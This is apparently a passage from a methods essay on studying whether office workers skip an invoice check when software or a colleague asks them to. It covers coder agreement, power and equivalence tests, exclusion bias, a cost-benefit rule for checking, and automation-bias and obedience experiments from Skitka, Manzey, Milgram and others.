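Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues took similar measurements in an office task in *Check the box!* (2023). Participants shortlisted job applicants using a dashboard that was wrong about three of the ten applicants for each job. The errors were visible only on the dashboard's second level, so the time each participant spent there, their clicks and the pages they visited showed how far they had checked.

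### Classifying what participants write

The two people who classify the participants' written messages shouldn't know which sender a message went to or what the participant did next. Someone else has to first remove any words that identify the sender, such as the greeting "Hi Maria".

The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives it, kappa is

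κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It assumes each message belongs in exactly one category, but "Are you sure? I'd rather check" is both a question and a refusal. It's simpler to have the coders answer separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this message a refusal?"

Suppose two coders each label 30 of 100 messages as refusals, and they agree on 90 messages. By chance they would both say "refusal" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "not a refusal" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76.

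Now suppose refusals are rare, and each coder finds only five, two of which are the same. They agree on 94 messages, more than before, yet kappa drops to 0.37, because two coders who nearly always say "no" will agree by chance about 90% of the time. *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests*, a study of back-pain examinations, reports percentage agreement next to kappa for this reason, and the clerk's study should do the same.

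Conventional labels for kappa rate 0.76 as "substantial" and 0.37 as "fair". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses these labels for surgeons' readings of scans but describes them as arbitrary. A stricter practice is to set a threshold beforehand. In *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity*, a third coder classified a random quarter of the answers, and the coders were to meet and settle their disagreements if agreement fell below 0.80. The written messages are secondary in the clerk's study, so a middling kappa would weaken any claim about who refuses more politely but would not affect the main result.

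### An example with 200 people per group

Suppose the study is over and the program has counted the people who submitted invoice 14 without opening the order. The counts used here are invented. The group with the unsigned notice is discussed later.

| Group | Skipped the check | Rise over baseline | 95% interval for the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 40 of 200 (20%) | | |
| System | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 points | 21 to 39 |
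| Colleague | 90 of 200 (45%) | 25 points | 16 to 34 |

Both requests clearly work. Even at the low end of the intervals, they raise skipping by 16 points or more.

The comparison between the two requesters is much less clear. The system is 5 points ahead, and the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.05

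or 5 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly −5 to +15. So the data fit a colleague who is somewhat more persuasive than the software, and they also fit software that is a great deal more persuasive than the colleague.

How many people would it take to find out? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

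(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people.

With 200 people per group, a study has only about a 17% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. The observed gap must be nearly 10 points to be significant, so any study that finds a significant gap in the right direction will report about twice the real size or more.

Testing whether it matters who asks therefore takes far more participants than testing whether asking works. Most laboratories can't put two groups of 1,560 people through a simulated office for about half an hour each. If people's checking on the first 13 invoices, as recorded in the log, correlates at 0.5 with what they do at invoice 14, adjusting for it reduces the number needed by about a quarter, to roughly 1,170 per group.

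### Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

The gap between participants' responses to Maria and the Invoice Assistant wasn't significant, but this doesn't mean they responded equally to both. A study that had little chance of detecting a gap can't show that there isn't one. Psychologists often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result.

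Equivalence testing checks whether a gap is too small to matter, since no study can show that it is exactly zero. The researchers first choose the largest gap they are willing to ignore, say 10 points in either direction. Then they run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the system leads by 10 points or more and one against the possibility that the colleague does. If the data rule out both, the two requesters count as equivalent for practical purposes. Researchers can reach the same decision by checking whether a 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10.

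In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −3 to +13. It includes zero and crosses the upper bound, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 1,560 people per group and the same 5-point gap, the interval would be about 2 to 8, and the gap would be both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, stress that these two findings don't contradict each other, since a large sample can detect a difference too small to matter in practice.

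The conclusion depends on the bounds. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for a particular bound can use the smallest effect their sample can detect. This would be a bad idea for the clerk's study, because 200 people per group gives a bound of nearly 15 points, and the inconclusive result above would then count as a finding of equivalence. A smaller study would have an even wider bound. Tomek and colleagues want authors to state the bounds prominently and justify them. For a practical justification, the researchers could ask people who run accounts offices how big a gap would make them train staff differently for requests from software, and fix the bound before collecting any data.

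Lakens's table of sample sizes gives some idea of how many participants this takes. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a bound of 10 points needs about 430 people per group, and a bound of 5 points about 1,710. Both figures assume that the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 5 points, showing that it is under 10 takes about 1,230 people per group.

### Several requests to one person

Sending 200 participants five requests each, all from the same sender, gives 1,000 answers. These carry less information than answers from 1,000 separate people, because someone who skips verification once will probably skip it again. If any two answers from the same person correlate at 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 333 independent ones.

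A mixed-effects logistic regression takes this into account. It predicts the log-odds of skipping, that is, the logarithm of the chance of skipping divided by the chance of checking:

log-odds of skipping = starting level + effect of the sender + effect of the request's position + sender × position + the person's own tendency

The last term accounts for some people habitually skipping verification and others habitually checking. "Sender × position" shows whether the gap between Maria and the software grows or shrinks over successive requests, which a single request can't reveal. For example, people may tire of the software sooner than of Maria.

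How a participant responds to a later request also depends on what happened at earlier ones. Someone who catches an error may be more careful at the next request, just as the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment checked more after the aid had once been wrong. To account for this, the researchers should add to the model whether the program planted an error earlier, which is random. They shouldn't use whether the participant found an error, because only people who opened the order could find one. The first request should remain the main result, since no earlier request can have influenced the response.

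### Why leaving people out can bias the result

Some participants will say afterwards that they knew Maria's message was part of the study. Removing them can create a difference between requesters that is absent from the full data.

Suppose that 40 people in the system group were suspicious, because the name "Invoice Assistant" made them think of studies about trusting AI, and only 8 of them skipped the check. In the colleague group, 10 were suspicious and 2 of those skipped it. Excluding the suspicious people leaves 92 skippers out of 160 (57.5%) in the system group and 88 out of 190 (46%) in the colleague group. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 11, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 22, and becomes statistically significant.

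The two groups are no longer comparable. The software's name made some cautious people suspicious, and they dropped out of the data. Equally cautious people in the colleague group had nothing to make them suspicious, so they stayed in and kept that group's skipping rate down.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, describe this bias in survey experiments that use questions to test whether respondents paid attention or took in what the researchers showed them. These questions are imperfect, since people can pass by luck or fail even though they understood. In one experiment the paper reanalyses, about 82% of the treated respondents passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 66% passed all three. When the questions come after the treatment, the treatment can also change who passes.

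The safe comparison is intention-to-treat, which compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they noticed or believed. Because it includes people who never read the sender's name, it estimates a slightly different effect from the one among people who did. Nakamura and Imai offer a way to estimate the effect among people who would have taken in the treatment. Their method needs at least three checks whose errors are unrelated once the person's real attention and background are taken into account. It could work for questions such as "Who sent the message?", but it suits suspicion less well because a suspicious participant has usually read the message very carefully.

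If researchers screen people before the message arrives, the sender's name can't affect who passes, because nobody has seen it yet. For example, the clerk has to flag an incorrect practice invoice before she can start.

Kupfer and colleagues studied whether people check a machine's recommendations. After looking at the data, they excluded four participants for being unusually fast in both tasks. These four may not have been taking part seriously, but very fast participants are also the ones most likely to have accepted the recommendations unchecked.

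People who quit raise the same problem, and they may not have made a decision that can be counted. Suppose ten people quit after reading the system's message and four after reading Maria's, and the figures above count all fourteen as not having skipped. The researchers can work out the largest and smallest possible gaps. If all ten would have skipped and none of the four would have, the gap is 10 points. If all four would have skipped and none of the ten would have, the gap is 3 points. Reporting that range is more honest than leaving the fourteen out of the analysis.

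### When skipping the check is reasonable

None of these figures shows whether the people who skipped were wrong to do so. For that the researchers need a benchmark, and a simple one is to check when

chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × loss if it goes through > cost of checking.

Suppose 5% of invoices are wrong, a comparison catches 90% of the errors, a wrong payment costs $5, and the comparison takes $0.10 worth of the clerk's time. Checking an invoice saves 0.05 × 0.9 × $5 = $0.225 on average, more than twice the $0.10 it costs, so the clerk should check. With the other figures unchanged, she could reasonably stop if fewer than about 2.2% of invoices were wrong.

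Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the value of the participant's time. At $15 an hour, a minute costs 25 cents, and skipping the check becomes the better choice. Researchers who want to call skipping a mistake have to make the check valuable enough that it would still be clearly worthwhile under a different wage estimate.

The 90% also depends on how long the clerk chooses to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which each further minute cuts the chance of having missed an error by the same proportion. If a full minute catches 90% of errors, half a minute catches 68%. At ten cents a minute, each half-minute costs 5 cents, but the first is worth 17 cents and the second only 5.4. A clerk who stops halfway gives up just 0.4 cents, so a short look at the order isn't necessarily careless.

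Lijo points out that she would need a long run of clean checks to learn from experience that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 2.2%, she would need about 134 comparisons in a row without an error. In the simulation, she has seen at most 13 comparisons before the message arrives, and two of them were wrong.

The analysis also depends on whose loss goes into the formula. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how much effort to put into checking the result. She weighs that effort against her own gains and losses, which are smaller than the institution's. In the paper's illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the institution. She may therefore rationally check less than the institution would like, even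 without bias or misplaced trust. The same gap exists in the clerk's study, where checking takes the clerk's own time but a wrong invoice costs a charity money and the clerk nothing.

There is some evidence that people weigh these things. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), participants solving mazes accepted fewer wrong answers from a simulated AI when a correct answer paid more. The stakes changed their behaviour in the expected direction, but this doesn't mean they calculate well.

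Comparing how often participants check with a benchmark for how often they should check also avoids the circularity of inferring complacency only when an error has slipped through. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that some researchers do this, which makes a finding of complacency depend partly on luck. A checking rate is also hard to interpret without a benchmark. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who draft records with AI, found that they verified about 70% of the output on average, but the survey couldn't show whether they were complacent or sensibly concentrating on the risky passages.

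### Why compliance doesn't prove deference

The benchmark also helps distinguish three ways a skip request might work. The clerk may take Maria's word that the invoice is fine and lower her estimate of the chance of an error from 5% to 1%. Checking is then worth only 4.5 cents, so skipping it makes sense. This is deference, and it may be reasonable. Or the clerk may think an error is just as likely as before but skip the check because refusing a colleague is unpleasant, which adds to the cost of checking. Or she may expect Maria to take the blame, which reduces her own loss. In all three cases she presses "Submit" without opening the order, so the logs look identical.

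If 40% of the 200 people shown the study's unsigned notice skipped verification, the 100 who skipped in the system group can be divided into three parts. About 40 would have skipped without any request, judging by the baseline group. About 40 more needed only permission, which the notice also gave. The decision of the other 20 or so depended on the software's name. So half of the system group complied, but at most about a tenth of the group could have been deferring to the software.

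Even this difference of 20 people is a net figure, since it would be the same if the name "Invoice Assistant" had persuaded 30 people and put off 10. The estimate is also imprecise, because the 10-point gap between the system and the notice has a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 20 points. For the colleague, the gap is 5 points and the interval includes zero.

Some of those 20 people may have been polite rather than trusting. In the larger version of the study, half of the participants read that the sender can see the purchase orders and half read that the sender can't, which is meant to separate trust from politeness. If 55% skip verification in the first case and 45% in the second, the 10-point difference is the best available estimate of how much people were taking the sender's word. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 390 people in each half, for each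 sender.

The invoices with planted errors also help researchers interpret agreement. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an experiment with an automated aid, participants agreed with the aid in 87% of trials. This doesn't show that they agreed blindly, because the aid was usually right and they could have reached the same answer themselves. When the aid was wrong, they agreed in 71% of trials. A clerk who opens the order, has the wrong account number in front of her and submits anyway might have trusted the sender over the document, missed the mismatch, or noticed it and decided that it was Maria's problem. The researchers have to ask her which before anyone tells her that the number was wrong.

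## Laboratory studies of people who could check a machine's advice

People skip checks without anyone asking them to. Since the 1990s psychologists have measured how often, by giving participants a machine that is usually right but occasionally wrong, and a way to check it. Nobody tells the participants that the check isn't needed, so they are in much the same position as the clerk's baseline group, and the researchers are measuring reliance rather than compliance with a request. The error rates range from about one in eight to four in five. The time a check takes also varies widely, from a glance at a gauge to several minutes of searching. In one experiment, participants could check the machine only against their own memory.

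### Missed events and wrong directives in a flight simulator

Skitka had 80 students fly a simple simulator for eight flights of about eight minutes each. Most of the work was using a joystick to stay lined up with a moving target. The students also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events in one corner of the screen and recommended which button to press.

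Each student went through 100 events, six of which the aid did not announce. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka counted any response as noticing, even pressing the wrong button, so a miss means that the student did nothing.

The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The average has no comparison group, because only students who received the wrong directives could follow them.

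Checking took only a glance, because the gauges and the map were on the same screen. Skitka had told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not always accurate. But to check, a student had to look away from a target that never stopped moving, and a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. The clerk's comparison takes longer, but she doesn't have to steer anything while she makes it.

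The students with the aid still got more events right overall, 89 of the 100 against 84 for those without it. They didn't think it was infallible, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who thought it gave wrong directives more often tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text states the opposite, that the people who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but that doesn't fit the correlation, because the question was how often the aid failed. It also isn't clear whether doubting the aid led students to check the gauges or the reverse, since someone who looks at the gauges will notice more of the aid's failures.

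The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between following wrong directives and feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Students reported this feeling after the flights, so their answers may describe what they had done rather than explain why they did it.

### A second person, a reminder and an order to verify

Skitka tested whether a colleague, a reminder or a plain order would fix this. The study used 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch the screen while working through a sheet of multiplication problems. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive, and each crew got one of three instructions before it started.

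| Instruction about the aid's directives | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| You can check them | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and here are the errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

Neither the co-pilot nor the word "Verify" made a detectable difference. Only the crews that learned about omission and commission errors followed significantly fewer wrong directives, and even they followed 43% of them. Nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of missed events.

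The order to verify turns an optional check into a verification step. Crews with the order followed about half a wrong directive fewer than crews without it. With 32 crews under each instruction and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the data fit anything from 0.4 more errors to about 1.5 fewer, so the experiment was too small to tell whether the order helps. Crews with the order still followed more than half of the wrong directives, which shows that many people who have such an order don't carry it out effectively, and the clerk's standing rule can't guarantee much checking either.

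The result for pairs is also limited, because the co-pilot had calculations to do and shared the monitoring with someone else, so each could leave it to the other. A second person whose only job was to compare the directives with the gauges might have done better. The reminder appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't indicate when to check.

### Opening everything and still following the machine

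Skitka's gauges were always in view, so she couldn't tell whether a student had looked at them. Manzey and colleagues logged clicks in their life-support simulation, so they could tell which readings a student opened.

In their first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of a diagnostic aid and 14 worked without one. All of them had practised diagnosing faults by hand the day before. The researchers warned the students with an aid that it wasn't perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was then right 18 times in a row and wrong the next time. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, with rates between 36% and 50% depending on the version. The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right.

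A check took a few clicks, and for the hardest faults it also took some interventions in the system. Students did this while an alarm was on and they had two small side tasks to keep up. Over the three blocks in which the aid was working properly, they opened more than 90% of the information they needed for a check. They opened 98% for the easiest faults and 91% for the hardest, so they checked slightly less when a check took more work. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed it mostly looked at the readings but skipped the interventions.

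Yet 11 of the 18 had opened everything they needed. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, whereas those who followed the aid spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. They were apparently still checking out of routine, but no longer paying attention.

The second experiment, with 88 students, supports this. Eleven of them followed a wrong diagnosis, six without having opened everything. Four of the other five couldn't correctly report what they had just looked at when the researchers asked. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. He is the only one of the eleven who fits the narrow definition of deference.

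An earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation had a different result. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had not finished checking it.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 students | 20% |
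| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Manzey and colleagues also mention another experiment by Bahner, with Hueper and Manzey, in which 21% followed the wrong diagnosis. So one research group, with similar students and nearly the same task, got rates from 12.5% to 74%. Half of the students in the experiment with the lowest rate had already seen the aid fail, which explains part of the spread. Most of it is unexplained, and a good deal may be chance, since some of these experiments had two dozen participants. I wouldn't quote any of these figures as the rate at which people follow a faulty machine.

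### What a count of skipped checks leaves out

The main measure in the clerk's study is whether she opens the order, so the 11 students who opened everything would have passed. A log that counted only skipped or incomplete checks would have recorded 7 of the 18 failures and missed these 11. With so few people, the true share of failures that follow a complete check could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which is too large to ignore even at the low end.

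This could hide an effect of the request itself. Suppose everyone still opens the order after Maria's message, but some people are already convinced that the invoice is fine, so they only glance at the order before submitting. The log would show no difference between Maria's group and the baseline group. Researchers could detect the difference by counting how many invoices with planted errors each group submits, including those that people compared with the order. That comparison is less precise because it uses only the half of each group with a wrong invoice, but a study that reports only the clicks can't show whether the checks did any good.

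As a remedy, an office could have the software open the order automatically with each invoice. Skipping would drop to zero, but the wrong payments might continue much as before.

### Practice with a machine that fails

Bahner and colleagues mainly studied training. They told all their students that the aid could fail, and half also saw it fail during practice, when it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. When the aid missed a fault in the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures didn't notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. At the next missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the students who had only been told about failures seem to have learned about as much from one failure in the test as the others had from practice.

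When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, however, students who had learned to watch for missed alarms followed it as often as the rest. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to learn, sensibly, which part of a machine is unreliable, but they go on trusting the other parts, perhaps wrongly.

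Practice works well when it matches the failure. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen a wrong diagnosis followed one at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one at the start. The students who saw the early failure needed about 20 correct diagnoses before they said they trusted the aid as much as they had at first. Even after their trust had recovered, they still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group, a difference that a questionnaire about trust would have missed.

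Warnings alone had little effect on the German students in the simulated spacecraft, but they helped Skitka's crews. The content of the warnings may explain the difference. The students heard that the machine could fail, while Skitka's crews also heard that people tend to rely too much on such machines and the two ways they do so. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two messages directly.

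The practice round shows the clerk that an invoice can be wrong, but not that a message from the Invoice Assistant or Maria can be wrong. Going by Bahner's results, the practice shouldn't make her much more suspicious of either sender, which the study requires.

### An AI's figures and the table they came from

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a report and one such figure, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could decide which ones were wrong. Workers could check a figure by reading the table, without clicking anything, and after the first few tables they spent an average of 48 seconds on each.

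Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They rejected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of those that were in the right place and broke one of the reporting rules printed at the bottom of the screen. Many of the people who accepted those last figures may well have checked them and missed the problem, so an invoice error of that kind could not be used in the clerk's study to tell whether the clerk had checked.

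A random half of the workers had to find and type the right figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Beck and colleagues present the resulting increase in missed errors as evidence that people take shortcuts at the expense of quality. But these workers were also slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a model that took account of who the workers were and how long they took.

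I find this the most useful result for anyone designing a study of skip requests, because the burden comes from disagreeing rather than looking. A clerk who opens the order and finds a mismatch still has to press "Flag". If flagging means filling in a form or having an awkward exchange with Maria, she may prefer not to open the order. Researchers who want to know why people skip a check should therefore keep the effort of flagging low and the same in every group.

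Two other attempts to change behaviour had no clear effect. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of the workers didn't improve accuracy, and it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. In the spacecraft experiments, one early failure made students more careful for hours, but those students saw a warning light stay red when they ordered the wrong repair. The emissions workers had to discover for themselves that a suggestion was wrong, so those who didn't check had no early failure to learn from.

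Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. Most of the workers whose views were known had given them a week earlier, in what looked like a separate survey, so the task can't have shaped their answers. The finding is still only a correlation, and fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey. A more serious gap is that everyone saw AI suggestions, so nobody knows how many mistakes people would have made with the table alone. Skitka and Manzey each had a group without an aid and could show that the aid caused errors.

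### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania let people consult ChatGPT while they answered reasoning and knowledge questions. In the 359-person experiment that Futurism calls the most striking, people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its faulty ones 79.8% of the time. They overrode faulty answers nearly three times as often as correct ones, so they did notice something, but usually not enough to reject a faulty answer.

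For the reasoning questions, the obvious way to check the chatbot's answer was to work out the problem, which is the effort people use a chatbot to avoid. For the knowledge questions, people who didn't know the answer had little in memory to check the chatbot's answer against. The 79.8% also applies only to questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. People who were sure of the answer had less reason to ask, so the figure probably overstates how often people in general would accept a wrong answer they could have caught.

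Shaw and Nave measured whether people ended up right or wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a third possibility, that a person declines to answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in writing, so the AI model they used was nearly always wrong.

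Without the AI, people in the first experiment left 36% of the questions unanswered or said that they didn't know. When they could ask the AI, that fell to 6%. In a repeat with stored answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100 in the experiments that measured it with no money at stake. But across all the experiments without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when the AI was available, so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right.

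Participants could perhaps have searched the web, but nobody told them to, and the researchers didn't record whether they did. The task had a basic payment of 30 pence, and searching for a detail that hardly anyone has written down might have taken several minutes. Participants could instead say "I don't know" without losing anything.

In three of the experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. With these stakes, people who could choose whether to ask the AI asked it less often, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But they still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% among people with the same stakes and no AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and people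 who saw it with money at stake got 14% right and declined 7%. At those rates, participants lost about 40 cents on average over six questions, when they could have lost nothing by declining all of them.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. I think that conclusion is too hasty, because the participants didn't know how bad the advice was, and a chatbot is often a better source on a film than a person who has never seen it. Their confidence of 76 out of 100 in an answer they had no way of judging is harder to defend. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall by as much when the AI is usually right.

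A clerk who doesn't want to compare an invoice with the order, but won't vouch for the payment either, can flag the invoice without opening the order, which is equivalent to answering "I don't know". The log should record these flags separately from flags that follow a comparison. If a request to skip the check leads clerks to submit invoices they would otherwise have flagged without checking, more wrong invoices will go through, but the share of clerks who open the order won't change.

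### Robots that had already made mistakes

Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, studies the same problem in scenarios with higher stakes. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs of targets for less than a second each, all marked as friend or enemy. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and participants could change their decision. The advice was random, and participants knew that it could be wrong.

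When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They could not check the robot's answer because the marks had gone from the screen, leaving them only their memory. Someone who is right 70% of the time should consider it a toss-up when a witness she believes to be equally accurate disagrees with her. Switching two-thirds of the time is more than an even split but not absurd, and it is weak evidence of what a clerk who can open the order would do.

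A newer experiment gave people more information for judging the machine's advice. Holbrook, Tyler Marghetis and their team sent 298 students through a virtual building with a robot guide. According to *За роботом хоть в огонь*, an article in the Russian newspaper Подмосковье сегодня, the guide got lost twice on the tour and acknowledged its mistakes. Then a fire or a shooting broke out. For the fire, the researchers added a heater and the smell of smoke. Of the students who received dangerous directions, 59% followed the robot ("nearly three out of five" in Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*).

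When the robot was switched off, these students looked for a way out by themselves. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an earlier version of such a building, in which the robot leads people away from clearly marked exits. If the new building has the same layout, participants could check the robot's advice by glancing at a sign. Acting on what they saw would have been harder, because it meant leaving their only guide in the middle of an emergency.

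The reported percentages don't show whether the robot's mistakes affected the students, because they compare different kinds of robot, not robots that had made mistakes with robots that hadn't. Perhaps everyone would have followed a flawless one. Still, the result contrasts with the spacecraft experiments, where one wrong diagnosis made nearly all students careful. The difference can't be explained by people distrusting only the part that failed, because the robot had already failed at finding the way, the same task it was later doing. Fear and hurry may have mattered more. The engineering students also had many hours of training, while the tour was short.

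Some evidence suggests that people take virtual fires seriously. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared matched real and virtual buildings in which a robot headed for a distant exit during a fire alarm, past nearer and more familiar ones. People's choice of exit was much the same in both. GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an older mock fire in a real building, where people also followed a robot that had proved unreliable, even though the researchers had told some of them that it had broken down.

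The Merced students followed a humanlike, gesturing robot much more often than plainer ones (69% against 46% to 49%). Whether they followed a robot had more to do with how much they liked it than with how intelligent they thought it was. In the drone experiment, the robot's appearance made only a marginal difference, so the effect may depend on the situation. But if liking a machine can lead people to follow it, they may well skip a check for Maria because she seems nice, complying without deferring to her as someone who knows better than the software.

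## Experiments that compare instructions from a machine and from a person

The students who followed a robot through a virtual fire might have followed a human guide just as readily. The experiment didn't test this because every guide was a robot. To find out whether people give a machine's instructions more or less weight than a person's, researchers have to compare responses to the same instruction from both. Stanley Milgram varied the person who gave the orders but never used a machine.

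### Who gave the orders in Milgram's experiments

Milgram ran 23 versions of his shock experiment in 1961 and 1962. *Meta-Milgram* lists how many participants in each version went on to the last switch, at 450 volts.

| Who gave the orders | Went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- |
| The experimenter, in the room (standard version) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The experimenter, who left and could be reached by phone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
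| A fellow participant whom the experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| A fellow participant without any authority | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The experimenter, while two other teachers refused | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The fellow participants and the two teachers who refused were confederates.

In the version where 4 of 20 people went to the end, the experimenter had left the choice of shocks to the participants, and the confederate merely suggested the levels. That result is usually read as showing that people don't obey someone without rank. When the experimenter instead put a confederate in charge before he left, 11 of 20 people went to the end, not far below the rate for the experimenter himself. With so few people, the true rate for the confederate could be anywhere from about 34 percentage points lower than the experimenter's to 19 points higher.

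*Meta-Milgram* attributes the low figure to the lack of a clear order. Obedience also fell to 1 in 40 when the experimenter let participants set the shocks themselves. The paper uses a statistical model to estimate the effects of 14 features of the experiments at once. It even estimates that having a peer in charge multiplies the odds of obedience by about four, but warns that this result may be unreliable.

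The fourfold increase probably has little to do with rank. People seem more likely to obey a peer sitting next to them than an experimenter who has left the room. The experimenter had left in both versions with a peer, so the model mainly compares the peer with absent experimenters in other versions. Only 24 of 80 people (30%) obeyed an experimenter who had left the room and given them a phone number.

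Other people's behavior mattered at least as much as who gave the orders. Of the conditions in the table, obedience was lowest when two other teachers refused, even though the experimenter was in the room and still insisting.

The model leaves out a version of Milgram's experiment that more closely matches the clerk's situation. She has a standing rule from the people in charge, and someone else asks her to break it. In Milgram's version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop and the learner urged him to continue. All 20 participants stopped. A person without rank evidently couldn't override the person in charge, but stopping was also kinder and easier, whereas the clerk has to do more work to follow the rule than to break it.

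### A costly rule from ChatGPT or from another worker

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) compared a machine with a person when neither was present. In December 2025 they recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw 20 coins on the screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until they pressed "Stop", and they earned whatever was left. The screen showed a minus sign that changed to a plus after 12 seconds, but participants didn't know how long it would take. The rule was to press "Stop" only after the sign had changed.

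Someone who ignored the rule could keep all 20 coins, worth two dollars, while someone who followed it kept 80 cents at most. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody. It also saved no time, because everyone had to wait until the 20 seconds were over. But the program paid out only one of the study's four parts, chosen at random, so the $1.20 difference was worth about 30 cents on average.

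About half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others read that an American Prolific user had. Before starting, they had to correctly answer a question about who had chosen it, and they saw the name again just before the task. Both statements had some basis in fact. In an earlier pilot, 28% of 291 Prolific users said they would impose the rule, and when the researchers gave ChatGPT the choice 100 times, it chose the rule in 45 of them.

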